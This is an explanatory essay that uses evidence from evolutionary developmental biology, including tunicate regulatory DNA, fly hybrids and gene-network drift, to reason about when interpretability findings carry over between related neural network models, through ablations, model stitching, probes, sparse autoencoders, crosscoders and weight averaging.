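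Without controls, a large effect can be meaningless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) removed connections associated with attention to the start of the text. This lowered accuracy by 67 points in Pythia-160M, but removing the same number of random connections lowered it by 89. In the larger Pythia-410M, accuracy fell by 19 points with the chosen connections removed and by 93 with random ones removed. The drop from 67 to 19 is consistent with more redundancy in the larger model, though the researchers could not test this at still larger sizes.

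Comparing against one random set of heads isn't enough either. The first set that Xu compared with OLMo's subject-suppressing heads raised accuracy by 5 points when disabled, which made the chosen heads look uniquely important. Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by 7 points on average, with a wide spread. Controls are least informative in the first layer, where heads process the input for all later layers. In OLMo, disabling five first-layer heads chosen for continuing sequences caused a drop of 81 points, but disabling five random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 58.

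## Step four: exchange parts and cross the two systems

Disabling a part shows whether a system depends on it, but not whether a related system's version could take its place. Researchers test this by transplanting a part from one system into the other and seeing whether it still works. Biologists can also cross two species, which combines all their genes at once.

### Regulatory DNA from two sea squirts

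Sea squirts are marine animals with tadpole-like larvae and belong to the tunicates. The sea squirt genera *Ciona* and *Molgula* separated about 390 million years ago, according to *Developmental system drift in motor ganglion patterning between distantly related tunicates* (Lowe and Stolfi, 2018). Their embryos are still so alike that biologists can match them cell by cell. In both, the core of the nerve centre for swimming has the same five pairs of neurons in the same positions, and one of these pairs expresses the gene *Dmbx*.

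Lowe and Stolfi took the regulatory DNA of *Dmbx* from *Ciona* and *Molgula*, attached each version to a gene for a fluorescent protein, and put it into embryos of the other genus. The *Ciona* DNA made the correct neurons glow in *Molgula*. The *Molgula* DNA made those neurons glow in *Molgula* but not in *Ciona*. It did produce stray fluorescence in other *Ciona* tissues, so it was not simply defective.

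The failure has two possible explanations. *Molgula* switches on *Dmbx* earlier than *Ciona* does, in the cell that divides to produce the neuron, and may use activating proteins that *Ciona* lacks in that cell. Alternatively, both genera may use the same activators, but the proteins and their binding sites may have changed together in *Molgula* until they no longer matched those of *Ciona*.

An earlier study, *Divergent mechanisms regulate conserved cardiopharyngeal development and gene expression* (Stolfi, Lowe and colleagues, 2014), examined the cells that form the heart and throat muscles and found that the result varies from gene to gene. The table combines the two studies.

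| Gene | *Ciona* DNA in *Molgula* | *Molgula* DNA in *Ciona* |
|---|---|---|
| *Dmbx* (swimming neurons) | Works | Silent in these neurons |
| *Mesp* (founder cells of the heart) | Weak, with stray activity | Silent |
| *Hand-r* (heart and muscle precursors) | Works | Silent in these cells |
| *Foxf* (heart and muscle precursors) | Silent | Silent |
| *Ebf* (neurons) | Very weak | Works |

Testing in only one direction would have led to the wrong conclusion about most of these genes. DNA can also keep its function despite extensive change. *Variable levels of drift in tunicate cardiopharyngeal gene regulatory elements* cites work on the gene *Otx*, whose regulatory DNA works across tunicate species even though its binding sites have been heavily rearranged.

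For *Mesp*, Stolfi and colleagues partly repaired the failed transplant. They added the silent *Molgula* DNA to *Ciona* embryos and made the embryos produce a *Molgula* protein, Tbx6-r.b. The DNA became active in 39 of 100 embryos. *Ciona*'s own version of the protein did not activate it. The *Molgula* protein also activated *Ciona*'s *Mesp* DNA in 58 per cent of embryos, close to the 62 per cent for the *Ciona* protein. The *Molgula* protein can therefore work with either genus's DNA, but the *Molgula* DNA needs the *Molgula* protein. Because the researchers supplied the protein in unusual amounts and places, the experiment shows that the two parts are compatible but doesn't show that they recreate normal *Molgula* development.

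The same approach failed for *Foxf*. Both genera need the same signalling pathway to switch this gene on, and the *Molgula* protein at the end of that pathway works in *Ciona*. Adding this protein still did not activate the *Molgula* DNA, so some other requirement must differ.

### What a successful or failed rescue shows

Very similar parts can also fail to replace each other. The fruit fly's Sex-lethal protein changes how cells cut and rejoin the RNA of certain genes. True and Haag report that the housefly's very similar protein had no effect on those genes when researchers made fruit flies produce it. The Mediterranean fruit fly's version failed too. The housefly protein did have some effect, since *Sex lethal*, a page of the online reference The Interactive Fly, reports that making fruit flies produce too much of it eventually killed both sexes. The page also notes that the fruit fly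 protein differs from the other two mainly near one end, in a region that may help several copies bind to RNA together.

This failure alone doesn't show that houseflies determine sex differently. Their protein might have controlled sex by acting on housefly RNA but failed to recognise fruit fly RNA. The better evidence is that male and female houseflies express the gene in the same way, so it can't be what switches development between the sexes.

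Biologists can also read too much into a successful exchange. In a rescue experiment, they replace a faulty gene in a well-studied species with the corresponding gene from another species. If the animal recovers, they often conclude that the gene has the same role in both species. Streit (2021), in *What do rescue experiments with heterologous proteins tell us and what not*, explains why that conclusion doesn't follow.

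He compares genes to the parts of electric switches. Suppose a part breaks in the push-button switch that controls the light in room A, and a part from a push-button switch in room B fits in its place. The switch in room B may have controlled a fan, but the repaired switch will control the light because it is wired to the light. The result depends only on whether the part fits with the parts around it.

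The nematode vulva shows how a successful exchange could mislead. Even if *Pristionchus pacificus* proteins could replace their counterparts in the pathway that induces the *C. elegans* vulva, this would not show that they help to induce the vulva in *P. pacificus*, which relies mainly on Wnt. Streit knew of no one who had done this experiment. He does describe a real difference of this kind, in which a signalling pathway seems to have opposite effects on larval development in the parasitic worm *Strongyloides stercoralis* and in *C. elegans*.

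A transplant therefore tests compatibility. To find out what the part does in the donor, researchers have to intervene in the donor as well.

### Rewiring a sea slug

The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* swim by bending their bodies from side to side. *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors* (Sakurai and Katz, 2017) compares the circuits that produce this rhythm. In both species, neurons on the left and right inhibit each other, so the two sides fire in turn. The circuits contain corresponding neurons, which researchers can identify individually, but they are connected differently.

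The main difference involves a pair of neurons called Si3. Sakurai (2017) explains in a blog post, *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper*, that Si3 inhibits other neurons in *Melibe* and fine-tunes the rhythm they generate. In *Dendronotus*, it excites other neurons and is part of the core circuit that makes the rhythm. Blocking Si3's connections with the drug curare lengthened the bursts of activity and slowed the rhythm in *Melibe*, but stopped the rhythm in *Dendronotus*.

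To check that the missing connections were responsible, Sakurai and Katz replaced them with artificial ones. They used dynamic clamp, in which a computer measures a neuron's voltage, calculates the current that a connection would produce, and injects that current into the neuron. The original rhythm returned in both species.

They then left the Si3 connections blocked in *Dendronotus* and used artificial connections to give its neurons the layout of *Melibe*'s core circuit. The neurons fired in bursts again, much as *Melibe* neurons do under curare. The difference in wiring is therefore enough to explain why the drug affects the two species differently.

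Of the biological experiments described here, this one comes closest to editing a neural network, because the researchers could set the strength of chosen connections between known units. It goes further than an ordinary transplant, since they moved a pattern of connections and left the neurons in place. The equivalent in a neural network would be to copy the connections between a few matched attention heads from one version of the network to another, then check whether the edited version responds to an ablation as the donor does.

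### Crossing two species

*Drosophila melanogaster* and *D. simulans* have the same pattern of large bristles on the thorax, but many of their hybrids lack some of these bristles. Each species' genes work well together, but the hybrid combines versions that have never undergone selection together. Suppose one lineage acquires a new version of gene A and the other a new version of gene B. Each may be harmless in its own lineage, yet the two may not work together. This is the classic genetic explanation for why crosses between species fail.

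The bristles probably disappear because gene regulation has diverged. Skaer and Simpson (2000), in *Genetic analysis of bristle loss in hybrids*, found that the loss depends on temperature during two periods of development. In both, regulatory DNA controls the *achaete-scute* genes, which cells need to become bristles. They argue that this DNA and the proteins that act on it have changed differently in the two species, so the hybrid makes too little of the genes' RNA.

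True and Haag report that hybrids between *D. simulans* and its closer relative *D. mauritiana* keep their bristles, and suggest that such defects may increase with time since divergence. *Genetic studies of three sibling species of Drosophila* also found that developmental defects were more advanced in hybrids of the pair that diverged earlier. But time alone can't explain the bristle loss. Takano (1998), in *Loss of notum macrochaetae as an interspecific hybrid anomaly*, crossed *D. melanogaster* with *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia* and found almost no loss, although both are close relatives of *D. simulans* and separated from *D. melanogaster* at the same time as it did. Takano traced much of the effect to the *D. simulans* X chromosome and concluded that at least one of the responsible changes arose there recently.

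The number of missing bristles also varied widely between strains of *D. simulans*. A single cross could therefore have made the two species look either fully compatible or badly mismatched. For the same reason, a researcher who combines two neural networks should use several checkpoints or fine-tuned versions of each.

### Joining the layers of two models

In model stitching, researchers run an input through the early layers of model A and pass the resulting activity to the later layers of model B. They usually put a small adapter between the two, such as a single linear transformation. They train only the adapter, then compare the combined model's performance with model B's.

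Two networks can be joined through an adapter even if they don't share a common descent. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), joined image-recognition networks trained from different seeds, and even by different methods, with little loss of accuracy. Descent matters more without the adapter. A direct join will normally fail between separately trained networks because their units are in different orders. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version, it has a reasonable chance of working, and a failure suggests that something has changed.

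The change may be only in the coordinates, meaning how the units divide up the same information. In the earlier linear example, an adapter that applies P⁻¹ between the mismatched layers removes the error completely. The failed join would have been evidence of a mismatch, but not of a new algorithm.

The adapter creates a different problem, because it may itself compute what the replacement layer is supposed to compute. Suppose we replace the first layer of that example with a random one whose hidden units compute a + 2b and 3a + b. The later layer takes *a* and *b* as inputs, and a linear adapter can recover both, so the output is again 2a + 3b. The exchange succeeds even though the random layer has learned nothing, because that layer preserves all the information about *a* and *b*.

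Large nonlinear networks can mislead researchers in a similar way. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. Even clusters of random noise could replace the early layers. If each image class has its own cluster, the adapter only has to move each cluster to the region that the later layers assign to that class.

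Researchers need to repeat the experiment with untrained early layers and the same kind of adapter. An adapter trained directly on the correct answers can learn the task, so its contribution is easier to limit if they first train it on general text to reproduce model B's activity, and only then test the behaviour of interest. They can also cut model B in two and rejoin the halves with an adapter to measure how much damage the adapter does by itself.

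| Direct join | Join with adapter | Adapter with untrained early layers | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Unnecessary | Not applicable | The later layers can use the other model's activity as it is |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Both models carry the needed information, in different coordinates |
| Fails | Works | Works | Little, because the adapter may be doing the work |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is missing or in a form that the adapter can't convert |

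Even the first row does not establish that the models share an algorithm. The clock and pizza networks both begin by placing numbers on circles, so the early layers of one might work with the later layers of the other, even though the algorithms differ in what happens next. As with Streit's switch, the combined model shows only that the parts fit. Joining the models at several depths, and in both directions, would better show where they stop being compatible.

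### Reusing probes and steering vectors

Researchers often want to reuse a tool they built for an older model, such as a probe or a steering vector. A probe is usually a weighted sum of the units' activity. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to the activity to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse a request. To test whether a tool transfers, they apply the old tool, without retraining it, to the new version of the model and compare the result with that of a tool made for the new version.

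The same change in coordinates can affect probes and steering vectors differently. The table shows this for the two equivalent networks described earlier, where the older network has hidden units *a* and *b* and the newer one has *a* + *b* and *b*.

| Tool made for the older network | Older network | Newer network |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for *a*: read the first unit | *a* | a + b, which is wrong |
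| Probe for *b*: read the second unit | *b* | *b* |
| Steering to raise *a* by 1: add 1 to the first unit | Output rises by 2 | Output rises by 2 |
| Steering to raise *b* by 1: add 1 to the second unit | Output rises by 3 | Output rises by 1, which is wrong |

The probe for *a* fails but steering for *a* still works, and the reverse is true for *b*. A developer who has checked only that an old probe still works can't assume that the matching steering vector does too.

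Real models also give mixed results. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after further training. The direction in activity that separates true from false statements was very similar in both, and interventions based on it transferred well. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed, and the base model's direction had only a limited effect on the later model. Base models don't refuse such requests consistently, so the difference in refusal directions may reflect a newly acquired behaviour rather than system drift.

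Researchers need to translate tools such as probes and steering vectors before moving them between models that share no trained weights. Chen, Merullo and colleagues did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) by fitting a linear map, plus a constant shift, from the activity of a small model to that of a larger one. The translated tools recovered much of the performance of tools made for the larger model. Such success shows that the models represent some of the same information in similar ways, but it doesn't show common descent. The map also needs the same controls as any other adapter.

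If a probe fails on a new version of the model, researchers can retrain it on a few labelled examples. If the retrained probe performs well, the information is still there, although the model may not use it. Researchers should also check whether the old probe still ranks the examples correctly. A constant shift in activity can push every score past the old threshold without changing their order, in which case a new threshold is enough to fix the probe.

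### Reusing and sharing dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a larger tool of the same kind. It describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long, learned dictionary of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Training one takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to keep using it after the model is updated. They can test whether it still works by replacing the new model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get.

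In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. The autoencoders transferred well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between base and chat. So common descent helps autoencoders transfer, but the amount of later change matters too. Chen and colleagues translated an autoencoder between models of different sizes and used it as a starting point for training a new one, which cut the compute needed for training by up to half.

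If a dictionary from the base model reconstructs the chat model's activity well, its directions still describe most of that activity. But the dictionary has no entries for concepts that only the chat model represents, and the average error can be small even when those concepts are missing. An entry may also respond to the same text in both models while later layers use it differently.

A crosscoder avoids choosing one model's dictionary by training a single dictionary on both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). The researcher feeds the same text to both models and records their activity, h_A and h_B. Each dictionary entry *i* has one strength, f_i, for a given piece of text, but two directions, a_i for model A and b_i for model B. Leaving out constant terms, training minimises

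|h_A − Σ f_i a_i|² + |h_B − Σ f_i b_i|² + λ Σ f_i(|a_i| + |b_i|)

The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The third, scaled by λ, keeps the description simple by penalising large entries and long directions. If a_i and b_i are about equally long, both models represent the concept. If b_i is close to zero, only model A seems to represent it. Because the two directions can differ, a crosscoder can match a concept across models even if its coordinates have changed.

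The penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Suppose an entry has a strength of 1 and its concept contributes an amount *c* to a model's activity. The best length for the entry's direction in that model is then *c* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in model A gives a length of 0.8, but a contribution of 0.2 in model B gives a length of zero. The crosscoder would assign the concept to model A alone, even though model B has a weaker form of it.

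Minder, Dumas and colleagues found this error when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). They also found a second error, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a separate entry for each model. Both errors became less common when they replaced the penalty with a limit on how many entries could be active. The entries that still belonged only to the chat model included several related to refusal.

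A crosscoder compares what two models represent, not how they use it, so it only finds candidates for further tests. Two models could share every entry and still combine them differently. A researcher can test for this by removing a shared entry's contribution from each model in turn and comparing the effects on behaviour.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Merging is the closest counterpart to crossing, though the match is loose. A hybrid fly has a complete copy of each gene from each parent, while a merged network usually has the average of its parents' weights, which may be a value that neither parent had. Researchers can also examine the whole series of mixtures between two models with weights θ_A and θ_B:

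θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

They measure the loss as *t* goes from 0 to 1. The models are linearly connected if the loss stays about as low as in the parents, and there is a barrier if it rises in between. The test uses no adapter, so nothing can learn the task while it runs.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used this method to find out how much training two networks must share to end up without a barrier between them. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its data in a different order. Standard networks copied before any training ended up with a barrier, although they had the same initial weights. For ResNet-20, the barrier disappeared when the copies were made after about 3 per cent of training. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on a harder task, needed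 about 20 per cent.

The ResNet-20 copies that separated 3 per cent of the way through training still trained apart for almost as long as those that separated at the start. Time apart therefore can't explain why only the later-separating pair could be averaged. The short period of training they shared made the difference. Biologists, by contrast, usually expect incompatibilities to accumulate with time since separation. The result supports the decision to count shared trained weights, but not shared starting weights, as common descent.

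A barrier between separately trained models may mean only that their units are in a different order. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the units of one network to match the other before averaging. This removed the barrier between some independently trained image classifiers, but only when the networks were very wide. Researchers should try reordering the units before treating a barrier as evidence of different mechanisms.

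Models fine-tuned from the same base model can also have barriers between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), fine-tuned many copies of the language model BERT on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test data but fell into separate groups. Models within a group could be averaged, but averages of models from different groups performed worse. Tests with specially designed sentences showed that one group largely ignored word order and another relied on simple rules about sentence structure.

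Like the fly hybrids, these averages revealed a difference that the parents' normal performance had hidden. However, BERT could not do these tasks before fine-tuning, so each copy acquired its strategy separately, and the difference is not a case of system drift. To look for drift with this method, researchers would have to choose a behaviour that the base model already had, average the model's descendants, and test the result on that behaviour. A fall in performance would show them where to look, but they would still need ablations in both parents to find which parts had changed.

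## Step five: estimate the expected divergence and decide what to re-test

Ablations and exchanges can show that a mechanism differs between two related systems, but not whether the difference is unusual. That depends on how much divergence we should expect between systems that far apart. An estimate of this also helps researchers who have many findings about an old model and can't repeat every experiment on the new version. They need some idea of how many findings will no longer hold, and which ones.

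### A null hypothesis for development

Church and Extavour, in *Null hypotheses for developmental evolution* (2020), suggest that biologists stop asking only whether a mechanism is the same in two species and ask whether it differs more or less than expected. The expected amount of difference is the null hypothesis. For a comparison of body structures or cell types, it depends on four quantities:

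- the time since the species separated
- how often lineages gain or lose the structure
- how often the genes behind it change their activity or function
- how often the laboratory method gives a wrong answer

Church and Extavour think biologists often tacitly assume that all four are low. If they are, any shared gene activity looks like good evidence of common descent. But if the time is long or the rates are high, unrelated structures can come to use the same genes by chance, and related ones can stop resembling each other.

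In their invented example, a fruit fly and a beetle both express a gene at one stage of development, and a second fly expresses it later. The branches connecting the three species add up to about 750 million years of evolution, during which the timing must have changed at least once. If it had changed only once across all insect lineages, which together span billions of years of evolution, these three species would be very unlikely to include that change. The true rate is therefore probably higher, but we can't tell from three species how much higher. If it is very high, the fruit fly and the beetle may match by coincidence.

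A simple model turns a rate into an expectation. Suppose a trait has two possible states and switches from either one to the other at a rate μ. If two species separated *t* million years ago, the probability that they now differ is

P = (1 − e^(−4μt)) / 2

At one change per 750 million years, two fly species that separated 150 million years ago would differ in 28 per cent of such traits, and a fly and a beetle that separated 300 million years ago would differ in 40 per cent. This expected share never exceeds one half, because species that have each changed many times still match half the time by chance. Real traits such as the timing of gene activity have more than two possible states, which makes chance matches rarer.

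For most traits, nobody knows μ. McColgan and DiFrisco say the frequency of system drift is unknown and hope that studying it directly will provide estimates.

### Measured rates

Odom, Dowell and colleagues, in *Tissue-specific transcriptional regulation has diverged significantly between human and mouse*, mapped where four regulatory proteins bind near 4,000 matched pairs of genes in human and mouse livers. Their study is the source of the well-known range of 41 to 89 per cent for binding found in only one species. The measured divergence also depends on whether one compares genes or exact binding sites. Even when the same protein bound near both genes in a pair, about two-thirds of the exact binding sites did not line up.

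Much of this divergence may have little effect. *Decoupling of evolutionary changes in transcription factor binding and gene expression* (2015) compared four closely related mouse species and found that binding strength and the activity of nearby genes changed largely independently.

*Comparative transcriptomics in serial organs uncovers early and pan-organ developmental changes* (Sémon, Mouginot and colleagues, 2025) instead measured gene activity in the developing molars of mice and hamsters. Mice have two more cusps on their upper molars than hamsters, which have kept the ancestral arrangement. The lower molars changed much less, so the researchers planned to use them as a control. They measured RNA throughout the development of both teeth and tested whether describing each gene's activity over time required differently shaped curves for mouse and hamster. It did for 17.5 per cent of genes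 in the upper molar and 21.4 per cent in the lower molar.

This is probably because the two teeth share many of their genes. In both mouse molars, for example, the signalling centres that form cusps produce inhibitors over a smaller area than in hamsters, which should make room for more cusps, but only the upper molar has the other changes needed to produce them. Sémon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a reanalysis of data from bats, whose forelimbs became wings while their hindlimbs kept a more typical form. The activity of 2,677 genes differed between bats and mice in the same way in both limbs, compared with 714 genes whose activity differed both between species and between limbs.

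These results fit compensatory drift, but some of the 21.4 per cent may reflect changes in the lower molar itself. The connections between its cusps changed, and mouse and hamster teeth differ in size.

Estimated divergence can depend more on the method than on the species compared. In *Comparative functional and evolutionary analysis of essential germline stem cell genes*, Arnce, Bubnell and Aquadro (2025) started with 366 genes that the stem cells of *Drosophila melanogaster* need to produce eggs, and looked for them in other flies. In a standard online database, 311 appeared to be missing from at least one of 11 species. A search of 17 species for the best match in each direction reduced the number to 79, and also checking the neighbouring genes reduced it to 30, or 8 per cent of the 366. One gene had seemed to be missing only because the available genome sequence split it across several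 fragments.

Even the 8 per cent figure is a total over 17 species. In any one species, between 1 and 13 of the genes were missing. The figure may also understate functional change, because a gene can be present but no longer have the same function.

The fourth example is the gene network that builds the eye. In *Expanding the fly eye gene regulatory network*, Navarro, Torres and colleagues (2026) compared *D. melanogaster* with the marmalade hoverfly; the two lineages separated about 90 million years ago. They predicted that one gene regulates another if DNA near the second gene is accessible specifically in the eye and contains a binding sequence for the first gene's protein. Among the 106 genes that qualified in both species, they predicted 700 links in both, 384 only in the hoverfly and 390 only in *D. melanogaster*.

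| Comparison | What counts as a difference | Share that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse liver | A regulatory protein binds near a gene in only one species | 41 to 89 per cent |
| Mouse and hamster, upper molar | A gene's activity follows a different course over time | 17.5 per cent |
| Mouse and hamster, lower molar | The same | 21.4 per cent |
| *D. melanogaster* and 17 other flies | An essential gene is missing from at least one species | 8 per cent |
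| Fruit fly and hoverfly eye | A predicted link exists in only one species | 53 per cent |

This table can't show whether livers drift faster than teeth, because each row counts something different over a different length of time. Even within a row, the percentage depends on which links are included in the total. The 53 per cent for the fly eye is a share of all links predicted in either species. Of the fruit fly's links alone, 36 per cent are missing in the hoverfly. The choice of genes also matters. *Comparative Transcriptomics Reveals Distinct Patterns of Gene Expression Conservation through Vertebrate Embryogenesis* (2021) notes a concern that highly active genes with routine functions in every cell can distort measurements of conservation. Only the two molar figures are directly comparable, because they come from the same species, genes and statistical test.

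### What predicts conservation?

If some parts of a mechanism change more slowly than others, researchers could concentrate their re-testing on the parts that change faster. Eric Davidson and Douglas Erwin proposed such a division in *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans* (2006). They argued that each major body part depends on a "kernel", a small group of genes that is very resistant to change because of its role in development and its internal connections. Connections elsewhere in the network can change more easily. On their account, kernels help explain why the basic animal body plans have lasted for more than 500 million years.

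The best evidence comes from sea stars and sea urchins, which separated about half a billion years ago. *Evolutionary plasticity of developmental gene regulatory network architecture* (Hinman and Davidson, 2007) describes a circuit of five genes that both groups need to form the endoderm, the tissue that becomes the gut. The circuit's connections are almost perfectly conserved, although the network around it has changed extensively.

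But some mechanisms for equally basic decisions have changed quickly. Pipid frogs, the family that includes the laboratory frog *Xenopus laevis*, have at least seven systems for determining sex. McColgan and DiFrisco report that the gene *dm-w* triggers female development in *X. laevis*, but that males of some related species also carry it and other species seem to lack it. They also describe experiments on the marine worm *Capitella teleta*. Its embryos lost the distinction between back and belly when researchers disabled the Activin/Nodal signalling pathway, but not when they disabled BMP, the pathway most of its relatives use for this. So neither the importance of a decision nor its early place in development guarantees that its mechanism will last.

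Similarity between the parts isn't a reliable guide either. In *D. melanogaster*, stem cells need the gene *bam* to start developing into eggs or sperm. *D. teissieri* can do without the gene, even though its protein is 75 per cent identical to the *D. melanogaster* version. The protein in *D. americana* is only 35 per cent identical, but when Arnce and colleagues disabled the gene, both sexes became sterile and their stem cells failed to develop normally.

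Navarro and colleagues looked for a general rule about which genes in the fly eye keep their regulators. Some genes had kept most of their predicted regulators and others had not, but this did not depend on how many connections a gene had or on its known functions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that dense connections protect a gene's regulation from change, because the researchers confirmed just one new link by experiment, and only in the fruit fly. They also found that a piece of hoverfly DNA worked in roughly the right places in a fruit fly, even though its binding sequences were not especially similar to those of its fruit fly counterpart. Some of the differences they counted may therefore have no effect.

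There are weak statistical tendencies. In the worm knockdown screen, the oldest genes were less likely to have different effects in the two species. This could help someone decide which genes to check first, but it can't show that a particular gene is safe to skip. Kernels have the same problem as character identity mechanisms, because they are useful predictors only if biologists identify them in one species before checking others.

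### The case for convergence in neural networks

We might not need a theory of drift for neural networks if training keeps arriving at the same solutions. A finding about one model would then hold for any other model that was good enough at the task, whatever its ancestry. Even if fine-tuning disturbed a mechanism, further training would tend to restore it or produce something very similar.

Several kinds of evidence support this view. Olah gives examples of the same features in separately trained image models. Induction heads appear in language models of many sizes, and Trott found similarly regular timing for previous-token heads. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count such recurring behaviour among five reasons to expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn.

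Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared models over the whole course of training. They used a small transformer with 16 attention heads and, for many words in context, estimated how much each head helped or hindered the prediction of that word. They then mapped the words so that those with similar estimates across the heads lay close together. Early in training, different kinds of words were mixed together. Later they separated into regions, and repeated sequences moved apart from the rest as the induction heads formed. Training three more models with different starting weights and data order produced very similar maps.

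The most ambitious version of the argument is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that as models improve, they come to represent the relationships between things in the same way, even if one learns from text and another from images, because all the data come from the same world. Fewer representations also suit a model that has to perform many tasks, and training tends to favour simple ones. As evidence, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to image models. The better the language model, the more closely its representations matched those of the image models in which examples were most alike. The scores were still low, at about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

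### Critics of convergence

One criticism is that these scores need a null hypothesis too. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that common measures of similarity rise as networks get wider or deeper, even if the networks have nothing in common. To estimate the similarity expected by chance, they recalculated the scores after shuffling the examples so that the examples no longer matched across models. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The same examples were still close neighbours across models, but the distances between them were not similar.

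*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises a different doubt. It compares two sets of small networks that each produce a single picture, such as a skull. People bred the first set on a website by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked from random variations. The researchers then trained the second set by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the internal organisation was very different. In the bred skull network, changing one weight could open the mouth, whereas similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture. Tiny networks that draw one image may be a poor guide to language models, but these show that how a network reached its solution can affect its internal organisation, even when the output does not reveal it.

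Wang and colleagues' maps are also limited evidence, because all four models had the same design, training data and way of dividing text into tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tokenization can strongly influence what a model learns.

Even perfect agreement between representations would not show that two networks use the same mechanism. Suppose two networks each have three hidden units that compute *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and both must output *a* + *b*. One network reads its answer from the third unit, while the other adds the values of the first two units.

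| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | a, b, a + b | a, b, a + b |
| Readout weights | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Output | a + b | a + b |
| Output without the third unit | 0 | a + b |

The two networks have identical representations for every input, so any measure of representational similarity would give a perfect score. But disabling the third unit destroys the behaviour in one network and has no effect on the other. In Xu's three language models, the same task depended on different groups of attention heads, which may be a larger example of this.

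Convergence is therefore a better reason to trust coarse findings than detailed ones. It is reasonable to expect a new language model to have induction heads somewhere, but much riskier to expect that a particular head will still be the one that matters for a given task. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to describe mainly coarse, aggregate properties, so it could succeed completely without predicting which heads a model uses.

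### Using the design without the rates

Biological rates of divergence can't be used to estimate divergence between neural networks. Species diverge through mutation and selection over millions of years, and no number of training steps corresponds to a million years. Even if one did, the biological figures vary too much to provide a useful default.

The design of the comparison may still transfer. Church and Extavour list four quantities, and a developer can measure a counterpart of each.

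| In biology | In a model lineage |
|---|---|
| Time since separation | Amount and kind of training since the shared checkpoint |
| How often the structure appears or disappears | How often further training creates or removes the behaviour |
| How often its genes change | How often the components behind the behaviour change |
| Errors in the laboratory method | How often a test gives a different answer on the same model |

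The last row is the easiest to measure and the easiest to forget. Suppose a team repeats its old experiments on the old model, with fresh prompts, and 10 per cent of the findings fail. On the new model, 16 per cent fail. If the experiments detect every real change, and *p* is the share of findings that have really changed, then

0.16 = p + 0.10(1 − p)

which gives a *p* of about 7 per cent. Without the repeat on the old model, the team would have more than doubled its estimate of how much the mechanisms had changed.

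Distance is harder to define. The number of training steps is not enough, because the learning rate and the data also affect how much a model changes. The comparison of LLaMA2 descendants showed that the version with less additional training can look less like its relative. A team could record several measures, such as the number of training tokens and the changes in the model's weights and in its answers on the relevant inputs, then see which measure best predicts which findings will fail.

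Unlike biologists, developers can rerun the history they are studying. They could take the old checkpoint and continue training several copies on the original data for as long as the real update took. The differences between these copies and the checkpoint would show how much change to expect from further training alone. If a finding fails in the updated model but holds in every copy, the new data or training method is the likely cause. This is too expensive for a large model's full training, but much more practical for a short fine-tuning run.

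The molar study suggests teams should also re-test behaviours they did not intend to change, because fine-tuning may disturb any task that shares components with the new one. How often this happens in language models is an open question.

### What 30 successful re-tests show

Suppose a team has several hundred findings about an old model. It picks 30 at random, repeats them on the new version, and all 30 hold. This is encouraging, but some of the others may still fail. If a share *p* of all the findings would fail, the chance that 30 random ones all hold is (1 − p)^30. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

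(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The failure rate could therefore still be almost 10 per cent. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of successful tests.

| Result | Highest failure rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 hold | 26 per cent |
| 30 of 30 hold | 9.5 per cent |
| 29 of 30 hold | 15 per cent |
| 59 of 59 hold | 5 per cent |
| 299 of 299 hold | 1 per cent |

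The calculation assumes that the team chose the findings at random. If it chose the ones that were easiest to repeat, or those it trusted most, the result is weak evidence about the rest. The calculation also assumes that the findings fail independently. Thirty findings that rely on the same sparse autoencoder may all hold or all fail together.

### Related models are not independent cases

If a finding holds in ten fine-tuned versions of one base model, all ten inherited the mechanism from that model, so they don't count as ten independent confirmations. Biologists call this problem phylogenetic pseudoreplication, which *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* explains as the tendency of related species to share traits because of their common ancestry. They have statistical methods to correct for it.

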